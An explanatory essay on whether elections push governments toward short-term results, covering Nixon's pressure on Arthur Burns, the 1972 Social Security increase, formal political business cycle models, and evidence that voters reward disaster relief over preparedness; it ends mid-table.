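# Do elections select for short-term results? Political business cycles, long-term investment and governments that direct AI

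## How elections could favour short-term government

Economists and political scientists have long debated whether elections push governments towards results that voters can see before they vote, and away from policies whose benefits come later. The best-known version is the political business cycle, a swing in growth, unemployment or inflation caused by the timing of elections. The standard example is Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign for re-election as US president. In the year before the vote, Nixon pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to make borrowing cheaper. Five weeks before the vote, about 28 million people received larger Social Security cheques, and the payroll tax rise that helped pay for them began the following January.

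### Nixon and Burns

Richard Nixon had reason to worry about the economy before an election. In March 1960, when he was vice-president and running for president, the economist Arthur Burns warned him that the economy would probably dip before November, and urged looser credit and more defence spending. President Eisenhower's cabinet refused. Unemployment rose and Nixon lost, which he blamed partly on the rise. Burton Abrams (2006) recounts in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* that Nixon later made Burns chairman of the Federal Reserve, and that by mid-1971 unemployment was 6 per cent, up from 3.9 per cent eighteen months earlier.

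Nixon began secretly recording his conversations that year. Abrams told Childs and Malone (2025) of National Public Radio that he listened to the reels at the National Archives. He made his own transcripts because no official ones existed and noise garbles many of the recordings.

In October 1971 Burns told Nixon that the banks already had plenty of money to lend, but Nixon dismissed this. Two months later Burns called to tell him he had cut the discount rate, at which the Fed lends to banks, to 4.5 per cent. Burns said he had done this partly to put his own policy committee on notice that he wanted more aggressive steps. Four days later the committee voted unanimously for easier money, though one member recorded "serious doubts" and the vice-chairman, Alfred Hayes, urged great caution. On Christmas Eve Nixon and his budget director, George Shultz, discussed how much further they could push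 Burns. Shultz thought it useful that Burns now knew he would not control appointments to the Fed's board.

Nixon knew that monetary policy takes months to affect jobs. On 14 February 1972 he told Burns, "I really don't care what you do in April," because it was what happened before April that could hurt him in November. Burns was already doing what Nixon wanted, as one measure of the money supply had been growing at an annual rate of 10 per cent for two months.

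The federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, fell from 8.7 per cent at the start of 1970 to 3.4 per cent in February 1972. Unemployment had fallen to 5.3 per cent by election day, and Nixon won in a landslide. Consumer prices rose 3.6 per cent in 1972, under wage and price controls, then 9.6 per cent in 1973 and 11.8 per cent in 1974. The federal funds rate reached 9.7 per cent in November 1973, and a recession began the same month. Not all of this was due to Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman. Abrams also counts the end of the controls as a cause, and oil prices jumped at the end of 1973.

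Nixon's pressure on Burns is well documented, but whether it moved him is disputed. Burns had his own reasons to ease monetary policy. He had argued for wage and price controls since May 1970, when Nixon and his economists still opposed them, and once the controls were in force he may have believed that low interest rates could restore jobs without adding much inflation. Many reputable economists also thought that 6 per cent unemployment left the economy plenty of room to grow. However, Burns's earlier writings, which warned against even gradual inflation, and the doubts of his own colleagues suggest that the pressure did affect him. Abrams leans towards that view but concedes that the question may never be settled. Another paper based on the tapes, *The Political Business Cycle: New Evidence from the Nixon Tapes*, concludes more firmly that Nixon manipulated Burns into creating the boom,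 and that he understood and accepted the longer-term harm. Nixon's attitude to the price freeze fits that conclusion, since he came to want it in place "right through the election", according to a recording quoted by Econlib (2016), though this is better evidence of Nixon's motives than of Burns's.

### Who timed the Social Security cheque?

Robert Ball (1973), in *Social Security Amendments of 1972*, traces the 20 per cent pension rise to Wilbur Mills, the Democrat who chaired the tax-writing committee of the House of Representatives and who proposed it in February 1972. Mills was running for president himself and, according to *The Cost of Living It Up*, was in effect daring Nixon to veto it. The legislative record conflicts with an economics textbook from Macmillan, which presents the rise as Nixon's own manoeuvre and says he arranged for the payments to start in October and the taxes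 in January.

Mills's bill would have paid the higher benefits from June and raised the ceiling on a worker's taxable earnings in 1972. Senator Frank Church, also a Democrat, wrote the amendment that moved the benefits to September and the higher ceiling to January 1973. The ceiling then rose from $9,000 to $10,800 a year. Congress attached the amendment to a bill on the national debt limit and passed the bill on 30 June, and Nixon signed it the next day.

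When Nixon signed the 1972 Social Security increase, he complained that it failed the test of fiscal responsibility and would add $3.7 billion to the deficit. He had asked for a rise of 10 per cent in his *Special Message to the Congress on Social Security* (1969), and Congress had since granted increases of 15 and then 10 per cent. But by 30 October, eight days before the election, he was telling radio listeners that benefits had risen 51 per cent in four years, the largest and fastest increase in history.

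The larger cheques, which cost $660 million a month, had already arrived in the first week of October, according to the Social Security Administration's *OASDI Benefit Amounts Under 1972 Amendments*. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Nixon took credit in a note in the envelopes, but Peterson (2022), in *Will America Grow Up Before It Grows Old?*, recalled that Congress barred a notice with the president's personal signature. Both may be right, because the wording reprinted in the textbook names Nixon as the man who signed the law but reads like an official notice, not a letter from him.

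This version of events makes the case more interesting as evidence about elections, because it doesn't require a conspiracy. Both the Democrats who ran Congress and the president, who thought the bill irresponsible, wanted pensioners' votes.

### Three claims inside one story

The political scientist Edward Tufte generalised from the events of 1972 in his 1978 book *Political Control of the Economy*. He argued that American and British governments expand the economy in election years and deliberately raise transfer payments, such as pensions and benefits, in the months before a vote. The worry about short-term government goes further than Tufte's argument and rests on three claims, some of which could be true without the others.

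One explanation is how voters judge the incumbent, the politician or party that holds office when an election is called. In retrospective voting, people vote on the incumbent's performance rather than the candidates' promises. This alone does not create a bias towards the short term, because if voters gave all four years of a term equal weight, a government would gain nothing by saving its good news for the end. The bias requires end-of-term weighting, in which voters give the last months of a term more weight than earlier ones. The bias can also be stronger if voters notice some policies more easily than others. Visible spending is spending whose benefits voters notice before the election, such as transfers, wages or new roads.

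Another claim is that incumbents time policy to exploit this. They can do so through the budget. A political budget cycle is a change in public spending, taxes or the deficit caused by the timing of elections. The Social Security increase looks like part of such a cycle, while the boom of 1972 and the inflation after it look like a political business cycle. Governments control benefit payments much better than they control growth, so budget cycles can exist without business cycles. *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* (Heckelman, 2001) points out that where researchers find no business cycle, either nobody tried to create one or somebody tried and the economy did not respond.

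Voters can reward a good economy even when incumbents gain little from manipulating it. *The Price of Popularity* (Golden and Poterba, 1980) uses approval ratings from 1953 to 1978 to estimate how much extra deficit it would take to raise a president's approval. It assumes that each extra $1 billion of deficit adds $2 billion, or 0.1 per cent, to national output. The resulting income growth raises approval by an estimated 0.103 points and the fall in unemployment raises it by 0.034 points, while the added inflation lowers it by 0.009 points. The net gain is 0.128 points, so raising approval by one point would take about $8 billion of extra deficit, while approval moved by 4.9 points in an average quarter.

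Golden and Poterba found no significant difference between election years and other years in deficits, taxes, spending, money growth or transfers. Their data cover only six presidential elections, so they could have missed a moderate cycle. But if every president had behaved as Nixon did in 1972, they should have found some sign of it.

The remaining claim is that long-term investment suffers, meaning policies whose costs fall now and whose benefits mostly arrive after the next election. Governments can time policy to suit elections without neglecting such investment. A minister who pleases voters by opening a finished bridge in October instead of January does almost no harm to the future. The Nixon case shows costs delayed until after the vote, which is not direct evidence that an investment was neglected. The law of July 1972 even included a long-term reform that tied future benefits to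 the cost of living. Nixon had sought this since 1969, partly to take pensions out of "biennial politics".

### Opportunistic and partisan cycles

An opportunistic cycle arises when governments set policy to win votes, so any party in office should produce one, with policy shifting as the next election approaches. A partisan cycle arises because parties have different aims. If one party cares more about reducing unemployment and the other about reducing inflation, policy will change after an election that transfers power between them.

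Nixon's first term shows how hard it can be to tell opportunistic motives from partisan ones. His administration began by tightening fiscal and monetary policy. According to *Public Concern about Inflation and Unemployment*, the federal budget surplus, adjusted for the state of the economy, grew by about $20 billion in 1969 (in 1972 dollars), while growth in the money supply slowed. An opportunist might do this to make room for a boom later, and a sincere Republican might do it because he dislikes inflation. The economists Robert Keller and Ann May took the second view in 1984, and counted only the expansion of late 1971 and 1972 as electoral manipulation. Heckelman thinks the whole sequence was probably electoral, because Nixon abandoned his party's economic principles so readily in the second half of the term, though he grants that nobody can be sure of the motive.

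Keller and May have the safer position. Both theories predict the early squeeze, so it does not support one over the other. The later expansion is better evidence, because Nixon combined it with wage and price controls, a departure from the usual Republican programme. However, some scholars believe that Nixon's first term inspired William Nordhaus's 1975 model of the opportunistic cycle. If they are right, the case cannot be used to test that model, only to illustrate it.

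### Incentive and selection

Elections might also shape government in two ways. Incumbents of every kind may change their behaviour because an election is coming (an incentive effect), and elections may change which kinds of politician hold office (a selection effect).

Two hypothetical mayors, Ada and Ben, have equal budgets. Ada prefers to replace old water mains, which nobody sees and which pay off over decades. Ben prefers to resurface streets. If Ada switches to streets in the last year of her term and goes back to the mains once she has won, the election has changed her incentives. If she never switches, and voters replace her with someone like Ben because they like fresh tarmac, the election has given the town a different kind of mayor without changing how any politician behaves.

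If every mayor spends more before an election, that shows the incentive effect but does not by itself show selection. When they all resurface streets before the vote, the streets no longer help voters tell an Ada from a Ben, and the mix of people in office may stay the same. To find selection, a researcher has to track who wins and then check whether the winners govern differently when they are under no pressure from an upcoming election. The distinction also matters for remedies. A longer term gives Ada more years to work on the water mains before she has to think about streets, but it also keeps Ben in office longer.

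American presidents offer a rough test of the incentive effect, because since 1951 the constitution has barred them from winning a third term. Rohlfs, Sullivan and McNab found in *Can the President Really Affect Economic Growth?* that after 1932 economic growth rose in the re-election years of first-term presidents and fell in election years under second-term presidents, as an incentive effect would predict. But there have been few second-term presidents, and voters chose to keep them, so the comparison also reflects some selection. Rohlfs and his colleagues attribute the extra growth to greater effort by the president, which would mean that an incentive to please voters can benefit them and need not lead presidents to fool them.

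### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theorists can use a formal model to show that short-term policy follows from stated assumptions about voters and politicians, and to find which assumptions the result depends on. Election results help test whether real voters fit those assumptions, since they show whether votes track the last year's economy more closely than that of earlier years. But countries hold few national elections, and the results do not show why voters focus on the last year. Voters may have forgotten the earlier years, or they may think that recent months are the best guide to how the incumbent will govern next. Experimenters can separate these explanations by controlling what participants see, although the stakes are small and the settings artificial.

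Budget data show when spending and taxes change. They are easiest to interpret where the law fixes the election date, because a prime minister who chooses the date can wait for a boom, in which case the boom determined when the election was held. Natural experiments come closest to isolating the effect of electoral incentives. They compare officials who will face the voters again with officials who will not because of a rule such as a term limit. Most of these experiments involve towns or states, and few involve national governments.

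Case studies can show a politician's motive in his own words, which budget data cannot, but they are poor evidence of how common that motive is. In 2001, Heckelman still ranked Nixon's first term as the strongest evidence for a political business cycle. Nixon recorded himself, which is why historians know so much about that term, and economists keep returning to it because it is extreme.

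## What the formal models predict

In 1971, the economist Milton Friedman described the cycle he would expect in America if policymakers knew precisely how their tools worked and were not bound by a firm rule. Unemployment would be lowest in presidential election years, and inflation would peak a year later. Friedman offered no model, but William Nordhaus of Yale supplied one in a 1972 discussion paper, published in final form in 1975. Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, attributes part of the model's success to timing, because inflation had become erratic, Watergate had soured Americans on their politicians, and other economists were showing that economic conditions affect votes.

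### Boom before the vote, slump after it

Nordhaus assumed that governments care only about winning and that voters judge them on past unemployment and inflation. He also assumed that lower unemployment today brings higher inflation, both now and later. Economists call this short-run trade-off the Phillips curve. Nordhaus (1989), in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, restated the model in a form that a reader can solve by hand. He divides each term into two halves and lets inflation follow

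$$\pi_t = \pi_{t-1} - a(u_t - u^*)$$

where $\pi_t$ is inflation in a half-term, $u_t$ is unemployment, and $u^*$ is the "natural" rate of unemployment, at which inflation holds steady. If a government keeps unemployment one point below the natural rate for half a term, inflation rises by $a$ points. It stays there until some government keeps unemployment above the natural rate. Nobody can buy permanently lower unemployment with a single burst of inflation. (Nordhaus also includes random shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, which the argument does not need.)

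On election day voters add up their displeasure with the term:

$$D = (u_2^2 + b\pi_2^2) + \frac{1}{1+\mu}(u_1^2 + b\pi_1^2)$$

Here $u$ and $\pi$ measure how far unemployment and inflation are from the rates voters would like best, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the first and second halves of the term. The parameter $b$ is how much voters dislike inflation relative to unemployment, and $\mu$ is how much they forget. At $\mu = 0$ both halves count equally, and at $\mu = 1$ the first half counts half as much as the second. The incumbent sets unemployment in each half to minimize $D$.

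In the second half, a small cut in unemployment wins votes in proportion to $u_2$, while the extra inflation loses votes in proportion to $ab\pi_2$. The incumbent keeps cutting unemployment until these balance, so $u_2 = ab\pi_2$. The incumbent ignores the inflation that remains after the election because $D$ does not include it.

In the first half the same cut loses more votes, because the inflation carries over into the second half, when voters remember it fully. The balance becomes $u_1 = ab[\pi_1 + (1+\mu)\pi_2]$. (Nordhaus solves the case without forgetting; repeating his steps with $\mu$ left in gives the extra factor.) Subtracting one result from the other leaves

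$$u_1 - u_2 = ab(\pi_1 + \mu\pi_2)$$

which is positive whenever inflation is above the voters' ideal. Unemployment is therefore high early in the term and low before the vote. After the election the new term opens with the inflation left over from the boom, and the incumbent squeezes it out straight away, because voters have the longest time to enjoy the lower inflation and to forget the lost jobs.

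In his illustrative simulations, Nordhaus sets $a$ at 0.8 and the natural rate at 6 per cent, supposes that voters would like 4 per cent unemployment, and in one case sets $b$ at 0.4. If voters also want zero inflation and weigh both halves of the term equally, unemployment settles into a cycle of about 6.6 per cent in the first half of each term and 5.4 per cent in the second, while inflation moves between 3.8 and 4.3 per cent. If the first half counts only half as much as the second, the swing in unemployment widens from 1.2 points to 1.9. Unemployment averages 6 per cent in both cases, the same as the natural rate, so voters live with permanent inflation and get no extra jobs over the term as a whole.

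The political business cycle appears even when voters remember the whole term and weigh every year equally, because a government still gains by delaying costs until after the election. Voters who give more weight to the end of the term make the problem worse, but they are not its only source.

The model's prediction also holds for politicians who are not cynical. Nordhaus gives the example of a party that cares only about its programme and values every year equally. By moving a little consumption from just after one election to just before the next, the party loses nothing by its own standards. It gains votes from people who remember recent months best, and it has to win to carry out its programme. If voters are as short-sighted as Nordhaus assumes, the example seems a good answer to critics who had argued that parties with real convictions would not bother with such manipulation.

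Nordhaus thought the logic applied to any choice between consumption now and consumption later. His examples include Latin American governments that borrowed abroad in the 1970s to keep wages up, and American officials who put off dealing with toxic waste and failing savings banks. A government that skips maintenance also increases consumption now at the expense of consumption later, so the model is relevant to long-term investment. But the argument from inflation carries over to maintenance only if voters fail to notice the decay before they vote.

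### How much the last year counts

Suppose voters forget at a rate that makes each year of a four-year term count half as much as the year after it. Going back from the last year, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, for a total of 15/8. The last year then accounts for 8/15 of the total, or about 53 per cent, and the first year for 1/15, or about 7 per cent. An incumbent who can move a piece of good news from the first year to the last makes it count eight times as much.

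The halving is illustrative, but it falls within the range of empirical estimates. Findley (2015), in *Hyperbolic Memory Discounting and the Political Business Cycle*, notes that Nordhaus originally assumed voters forget at only 3 per cent a year, while later estimates ranged from 50 to 144 per cent. In the usual formula, a forgetting rate of $r$ multiplies a memory's weight by $e^{-r}$ each year, so halving corresponds to a rate of about 69 per cent, and a rate above 100 per cent still leaves some memory. The table applies this formula to each rate, treating every year as a single block.

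| Forgetting rate per year | Weight of first year | Weight of last year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 3% (Nordhaus's assumption) | 24% | 26% |
| 50% (low estimate) | 10% | 46% |
| 69% (halving) | 7% | 53% |
| 144% (high estimate) | 1% | 77% |

At a forgetting rate of 3 per cent, the last year of a term counts for hardly more than the first. At the rates researchers later estimated, the last year dominates, but the model then predicts implausibly large swings in unemployment. When Findley put low, moderate and high forgetting rates into Nordhaus's framework, unemployment swung by 7, 26 and 91 percentage points over a term. At the high rate, it would start at 95 per cent and fall to 4 per cent by election day. In the eleven American recessions between 1948 and the time Findley wrote, unemployment moved by an average of 3.4 points.

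Findley's remedy is to replace the standard formula, in which every memory fades at the same rate, with one based on memory experiments. Psychologists have known since the 1890s that recent memories fade fast and older ones fade slowly. Voters with such memories forget much of the last year but still remember a fair amount of the year the incumbent took office. An early slump still loses the incumbent votes on election day, so this limits how large a slump the incumbent will cause. With the memory curve that usually fits the laboratory data best, the predicted swing was between 2.7 and 2.9 points at all three levels of forgetting.

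That makes the cycle close in size to ordinary recessions, though it doesn't show that elections cause recessions. Findley points out that a cycle this small could also explain why researchers often disagree about whether it exists.

### Would voters learn the pattern?

A more basic objection comes from the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people use all the information they have and do not keep making the same mistake. Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace helped to launch the theory with a paper published in April 1975, the same month as Nordhaus's article. Elections follow a known timetable, so if governments inflate the economy before every one, workers, firms and voters ought to notice.

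The objection has one part about the economy and another about votes. Alesina (1988), in *Macroeconomics and Politics*, sets out the economic part in a short model. Unions and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect, and output rises above normal only if inflation is higher than expected. A government that wants extra output therefore has a reason to create surprise inflation, but unions know this and ask for higher wages from the start. Inflation ends up higher than anyone wants, and output stays at its normal level.

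In Dubois's simplified version of Nordhaus's model, rational expectations also remove the electoral boom, but the government chooses zero inflation. It can achieve this only if it can bind itself in advance; otherwise the result is Alesina's excess inflation. A promise is not enough, because if the unions believed it and signed for low wages, the government could gain by breaking it and creating surprise inflation. The unions expect this, so unless something binds the government, they ask for wages high enough to allow for that inflation.

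The criticism about votes is more serious because it applies to any trick to make a government look good. In *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, Rogoff and Sibert (1988) ask why voters should like a candidate who cuts taxes at the wrong time, and why they should take the cut as a sign of good government to come. They add that Nordhaus had conceded in 1975 that his cycle would vanish once voters understood it. By 1989 Nordhaus expected political cycles to fade gradually as people learned, much as profitable patterns in financial markets do. But he also noted that few researchers had tested whether voters were as rational as the critics assumed.

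Some political cycles are possible even under rational expectations, and Alesina proposed a partisan one. Suppose, for illustration, that a left-wing party would run inflation at 6 per cent and a right-wing party at 2 per cent, and that each has an even chance of winning. Unions that sign contracts before the vote will plan for 4 per cent. If the left wins, inflation is higher than planned and output rises for a while. If the right wins, inflation is lower than planned and output falls. The effect fades once the unions sign new contracts. The surprise comes from the uncertain election result, so the cycle does not depend on anyone being fooled. But the model cannot explain a boom before the vote, which is what Nordhaus wanted to explain.

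### Tax cuts as a signal of competence

Rogoff and Sibert revived the theory of the pre-election cycle without assuming that voters are foolish. They looked at taxes, spending and money growth instead of unemployment. In their model, voters fully understand the incumbent's incentives, but for a short time they know less than the incumbent about how well the government is doing.

In the model, every government has to provide the same services, and a more competent one needs less revenue to do so. A government can raise revenue through an ordinary tax, which does not damage the economy, or by printing money, which does. Competence lasts for a while, so voters benefit from keeping a government that is competent this year. The incumbent learns how competent it is before voters do, and sets the tax. Voters see their tax bills and then vote. They find out how competent the government was only after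 the election, when it prints money to cover any shortfall.

An example with two possible governments shows why this leads to a cycle. Suppose public services cost 100. A strong government saves 20 through good management, so a tax of 80 would cover its costs. A weak government saves only 10 and needs 90. If the strong government charges 80, the weak one can do the same and print the missing 10. To set itself apart, the strong government cuts its tax to 75 and prints 5. The weak one would have to print 15 to match that, and the damage from printing money grows faster than the amount printed. If that damage outweighs the benefit of the extra votes, the weak government charges 90 instead, and voters can tell which government they have. The strong government has still harmed the economy a little, because charging 80 would not have proved its competence.

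When there are many levels of competence, the least competent government does not cheat at all, since voters will recognise it anyway. Governments in the middle cheat most. They have worse governments just below them to shake off, and they are in the range where a slightly better reputation adds most to the chance of winning. Very competent governments can afford to relax. (The pattern changes if there is a ceiling on taxes, because a very weak government may then have to print money just to pay its bills.)

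The model also predicts that a rise in popularity makes weak incumbents cheat more, although it may make strong ones cheat less. When a weak incumbent is far behind, a slightly better reputation hardly changes its chances of winning. Popularity gained for some other reason can bring it close enough for a tax cut to matter.

All this depends on what voters can find out. Rogoff and Sibert assume that nobody gives voters free, complete and unbiased information about the government's performance, and that it isn't worth a voter's time to look for it, since one vote almost never decides an election. They also assume that politicians care at least a little about the public's welfare. If politicians cared only about winning, a less competent government would match any tax cut, whatever the harm to the public, and voters could learn nothing about competence from their tax bills.

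*Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff, 1990) extends the idea from taxes to the composition of the budget. Voters see taxes and day-to-day public spending before they vote, but they see government investment only later. A competent mayor can provide a better bus service than an incompetent one while giving up less elsewhere. So before the election she runs more buses than the town needs and puts off work on the sewers. In this model, long-term investment suffers directly because competent politicians are trying to prove their competence.

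A ban on the extra spending might therefore do harm. Rogoff argued that trying to suppress the cycle can destroy information that voters use, or push politicians towards more wasteful ways of showing their competence. If the mayor cannot run extra buses, voters may find it harder to tell her from a worse candidate. In Rogoff and Sibert's model, elections in general cause some waste but also produce more competent governments on average. The less voters learn from pre-election spending, the less there is to gain from tolerating the waste.

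### When every incumbent overspends

In Rogoff's model, politicians know how competent they are. Nordhaus remarked in a footnote that politicians are often the last to find out about their own incompetence. In Min Shi and Jakob Svensson's model, from *Political Budget Cycles* (2006), incumbents have to choose their policy before they know how competent they will prove to be. Competent and incompetent incumbents therefore face the same borrowing decision, and all of them overspend by the same amount.

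Suppose that taxes pay for 100 units of services, and that a government's competence adds or subtracts a few units. Some voters see the services but not the borrowing. If an incumbent borrowed enough for 5 more units and these voters didn't expect it, they would take the extra as a sign of competence. But they know incumbents have this incentive, so they expect the borrowing and subtract 5 from whatever they see. An incumbent who refuses to borrow now looks 5 units worse than she is. So all incumbents borrow, even though voters judge them correctly on average and the borrowing gains them nothing on average. The figures are illustrative, but the incentive is the same for any amount of expected borrowing.

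The overspending grows with the share of uninformed voters, because an extra unit of hidden borrowing then impresses more people. It also grows with what politicians stand to gain from office. Morozumi, Veiga and Veiga (2014), in *Electoral effects on the composition of public spending and revenue*, report that Shi and Svensson used both effects to explain why budget cycles are larger in developing countries than in rich ones.

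The two kinds of model have different implications for reform. In Rogoff's, voters learn something about the incumbent from the size of the distortion, so a ban would deprive them of that information. In Shi and Svensson's, all incumbents borrow the same amount, and voters judge competence from what is left after they subtract it, so they would lose no information if a rule stopped the borrowing. Better public accounts would help in both, because voters would have less to guess at.

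### Effort moves to what voters can measure

Politicians also have to divide their time and attention among tasks, some of which voters can judge more easily than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied the general problem of how employers should pay people who do several tasks. If an employer rewards only the task that is easy to measure, a sensible worker takes effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear speech. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about all the tasks may do better with a weak reward, or none, for the one that is easy to measure.

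Ada, the mayor who would rather replace water mains than resurface streets, faces the same problem. Say she has ten months of staff time, and that the benefit from each job is the square root of the months she gives it, so that the first months do the most good. The town does best if she gives five months to each. Suppose that voters notice only the streets, and that Ada cares as much about the votes she wins there as about the good the streets do. The value to her of each month on the streets then doubles. She gives the streets eight months and the mains two, the split at which a little more time on either is worth the same to her. The town's total benefit falls by about 5 per cent.

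If voters care even more about the streets, so that the votes are worth twice as much to her, the split becomes nine months to one and the loss grows to about 11 per cent. These figures are also illustrative. Ada works just as hard in every case, and the streets do improve. More information about one part of a politician's work can leave people worse off if it comes without information about the rest.

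Anandi Mani and Sharun Mukand (2007) applied this reasoning to elections in *Democracy, Visibility and Public Good Provision*. In their model, voters judge the government's competence by the results they see, and politicians put resources into the services whose results voters can learn most from. Visibility here covers more than how easily voters can see a result. A famine is a clear failure, and a government that prevents one gets the credit. Chronic malnutrition does great harm too, but it has many causes, so voters can learn little about the government's competence from a small improvement. Democracies may therefore be good at preventing famine and still neglect malnutrition.

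Long-term investment is at a disadvantage because its results tend to arrive after the vote, and by then it is hard to tell which government deserves the credit. The multitask argument predicts that governments will neglect whatever is hard for voters to judge, which is often, but not always, whatever pays off late. Voters can see a half-built bridge that will not open for years, but they may miss a repair that takes effect within months.

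### How selection could add up

The models above explain how an election changes Ada's incentives, but they explain little about Ben, who prefers short-term projects anyway. Voters in Rogoff's models do select among politicians, but they select for competence. Modeling selection for short-term politicians requires a separate calculation, and the one below uses illustrative numbers.

Suppose that short-term politicians like Ben win re-election with probability 0.6 and far-sighted ones like Ada with probability 0.5. When a seat falls open, a newcomer takes it, and half of all newcomers are of each kind. If $s$ is the share of seats that short-term politicians hold, $0.6s$ is the share they keep at the next election. The share of all seats that fall open is $0.4s + 0.5(1-s)$, or $0.5 - 0.1s$, and short-term newcomers take half of these. The new share is

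$$s' = 0.6s + 0.5(0.5 - 0.1s) = 0.55s + 0.25$$

The share stops changing when $s = 0.55s + 0.25$, which gives $s = 5/9$, or about 56 per cent. Short-term politicians serve 2.5 terms on average and far-sighted ones serve 2, so if equal numbers of each enter, they hold seats in the ratio 5 to 4, which gives the same share.

A ten-point advantage at every election raises short-term politicians' share of offices to less than six points above an even split, because far-sighted newcomers keep arriving and offset most of the effect. Even if short-term politicians won re-election 80 per cent of the time, their share would settle at only 71 per cent.

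Now suppose that newcomers copy the people already in office. Parties might recruit candidates who resemble past winners, or ambitious people might study how the winners did it. Short-term newcomers then take a share $s$ of the open seats instead of half, so

$$s' = 0.6s + s(0.5 - 0.1s) = s + 0.1s(1-s)$$

The last term is positive whenever there are politicians of both kinds, so the share of short-term politicians rises at every election and approaches 100 per cent. Far-sighted politicians lose their seats slightly more often, which leaves fewer of them for the next newcomers to copy.

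Starting from an even split, the short-term share is 52.5 per cent after one election, with or without copying. With copying, it reaches about 73 per cent after ten elections and passes 90 per cent after 22, which is 88 years of four-year terms, but without copying it never gets above 56 per cent. A researcher with data on two or three elections could easily fail to tell the two cases apart.

In the long run, therefore, who enters politics and whom they imitate matter more than who wins re-election. With copying, even a one-point advantage in re-election would end with short-term politicians in every seat, though it would take far longer. Without copying, the result depends largely on the mix of newcomers. If 70 per cent of them were short-term and both kinds won re-election equally often, short-term politicians would hold 70 per cent of seats, compared with the 56 per cent that the ten-point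 advantage produced by itself. Measuring a selection effect therefore requires knowing which incumbents lose, who runs for the empty seats, and whether sitting politicians such as Ada start to govern like Ben after watching him win.

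## Election results: what voters reward

Economists who model political cycles disagree about how much voters understand, but nearly all assume that voters reward recent results. American presidential elections fit that assumption fairly well, because the vote follows the economy of the election year more closely than that of earlier years. But across countries, deficits don't seem to help incumbents get re-elected, and in rich countries they make defeat more likely.

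### The economy in the year before the vote

In 1971 the political scientist Gerald Kramer published a statistical study of how American elections respond to the economy. Achen credits Kramer with showing that the key variable was personal income, not unemployment or inflation. Kramer assumed that voters look only at how incomes have changed since the previous year. Later studies have strongly supported him, though a few find that voters put a little weight on the year before that. The economist Ray Fair reached a similar view in 1978, using presidential elections from 1916 to 1976.

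*Partisan Biases in Economic Accountability* (Bartels, 2007) uses this habit to explain why Republicans did very well in presidential elections from 1968 onwards despite a weaker economic record. As Nyhan (2005) summarises Bartels's work, Democratic presidents since the Second World War have presided over faster growth and lower unemployment than Republican ones, without much more inflation. In election years, however, pre-tax incomes grew by only about 1 per cent on average under Democrats and much faster under Republicans. Bartels could not fully explain this timing.

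If Bartels is right, American voters have chosen Democrats less often than they would have if they had weighed all four years of a term equally, instead of giving more weight to the end. That would be a selection effect, and it would exist even if no president ever timed a policy to suit an election.

Researchers have few elections to study. Americans chose a president only fifteen times between 1948 and 2004, the period of Bartels's income data. Fifteen results are not many for comparing the four years of a term, which requires estimating a separate effect for each year and should also account for wars and how long the party has held office. Even the simplest comparison needs a correlation of about 0.51 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so one unusual election can determine whether a result is significant. Researchers can also choose between national output and personal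 income, and between the last quarter, the last two quarters and the last year. If they try several combinations and report only the one that fits best, the result will look stronger than it is. Fair's longer series helps a little, but it includes elections from before voters had heard of gross national product.

*Economic determinants*, a review of research on the economy and changes of government, cites a 1997 comparison by Wilkin, Haller and Norpoth, who found that election-year growth affects the vote for the main governing party in many countries. The American pattern is therefore unlikely to be just an accident of a small sample, although exactly how much weight voters give the last year remains uncertain.

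Voters might still be right to concentrate on the last year if it is the best guide to how the incumbent will govern next. If voters were choosing good economic managers this way, the parties they kept in office should have gone on to deliver more growth than the ones they dismissed. Achen and Bartels tested this in *Musical Chairs* and found no sign of it. Voters had been slightly less supportive of the incumbents who later presided over rapid income growth, and the relationship became more strongly negative when Achen and Bartels added control variables.

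That result counts against the charitable explanation, but it rests on the same few elections. Oil shocks and recessions that no president controls could also hide a modest difference in competence. It seems safe to conclude that election-year growth affects votes but is a poor guide to the next four years. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz later ran experiments to test whether voters weight it heavily because they forget the earlier years or because they use it as a shortcut for judging the whole term.

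### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

Natural disasters are a better test than economic growth of whether voters reward good policy, because governments control so little of growth. Disasters also happen independently of the election calendar, and public accounts show what the government spent before and after them.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in about 3,000 counties. For each election, they added up the previous three years of spending. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, and firefighter training.

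Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when that county had received unusually large sums. Because counties differ persistently in how they vote and how often they flood, a simple comparison between them would mislead. They therefore compared each county with its own average, after removing nationwide changes in each election, and controlled for the incumbent party's previous vote in the county.

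Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. When the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. They found no gain from preparedness spending, which had a slightly negative estimated effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

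The preparedness spending that voters ignored was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra compared the disaster damage in each county with the preparedness money it had received over the previous two election cycles. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending was associated with about 0.105 per cent less damage in the current cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million, while the extra spending came to only $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year cycle.

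Levees keep working after that. Healy and Malhotra assumed that levees lose 6 per cent of their effectiveness a year and that money could earn 4 per cent elsewhere. On those assumptions, each cycle's savings are worth about 68 per cent of the previous cycle's, and the savings total about $15 for every dollar spent.

The margin of error on the damage estimate puts the $15 figure in a range of about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if officials built the most useful levees first. But few public programmes can match even $3 of savings for each $1 spent, and the government was moving away from this spending.

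| Election | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness for each $1 of relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $0.28 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $0.14 |
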